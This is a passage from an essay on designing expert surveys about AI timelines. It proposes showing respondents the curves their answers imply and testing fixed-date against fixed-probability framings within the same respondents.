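Surveys could also show respondents the curve that their answers imply. Adamczewski notes that ESPAI respondents, who typed numbers into boxes, never saw the curve that analysts later fitted. Müller and Bostrom's survey gave live feedback when respondents divided 100% among possible effects of AI, showing the running total in green if it came to 100% and in red if it didn't. A similar check on dates would catch empty boxes and probabilities that fall over time while respondents could still fix them. It might also alert people who had misread the question as asking them to divide up 100%.

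Showing respondents the curve fitted to their answers might also narrow the framing gap. Someone who answers 5, 20 and 50 years for chances of 10%, 50% and 90% would see that this implies a chance of roughly 77% within 40 years, and might find that too high. Nobody seems to have tested this in an AI survey. One risk is that respondents accept a shape that the software chose, especially beyond their last answer. Surveyors should therefore save the original answers before showing the curve, which also keeps the results comparable with earlier surveys.

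The most informative change would be to ask the same person both ways. Asking alone is not enough, since Hansson's students gave conflicting answers in the two formats. Two AI surveys offer loose comparisons, and in both of them the request for a year produced the *later* forecast, the reverse of the usual gap:

- Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked what share of paid tasks AI could do at fixed dates. The medians were 40% in five years and 60% in ten, which puts 50% at about seven and a half years. Asked when AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do half of all tasks, the median respondent said 10 years.
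- The Forecasting Research Institute asked about the longest software tasks that AI completes with 80% success. The record was 1.5 hours in April 2026, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. At that pace it would pass 8 hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert's date for 8 hours was 2030.

The fixed-date questions here asked for a quantity, not a probability, and the experts may have expected progress to slow down. A proper test would ask each respondent the HLMI question in both framings, in random order, then point out any conflict and ask them to resolve it. The first answers would stay comparable with earlier rounds. Respondents would only have to fill in three more boxes and think briefly, and only a few hundred people would need to do this.

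The settled answers would also bear on the dispute over pooling. If both groups end up near 25 years, researchers have an opinion that each question distorts, and the pooled date is a fair estimate of it. If both end up near 34, the fixed-probabilities question was the misleading one. If they stay 17 years apart, what people think depends largely on which question they see first, so the purists are right.

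Mixing the framings in a quick online form could well confuse people, so a standing panel is a better place to try this. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, about three times as long as an ESPAI respondent. The panel can also repeat a question months later, when few people will remember their first answer. In fact, 264 experts and superforecasters have already answered a question about AI's impact on society twice, nine months apart. If the institute repeated a timelines question and switched the framing for a random half of respondents, the other half would show how much answers change when the framing stays the same.
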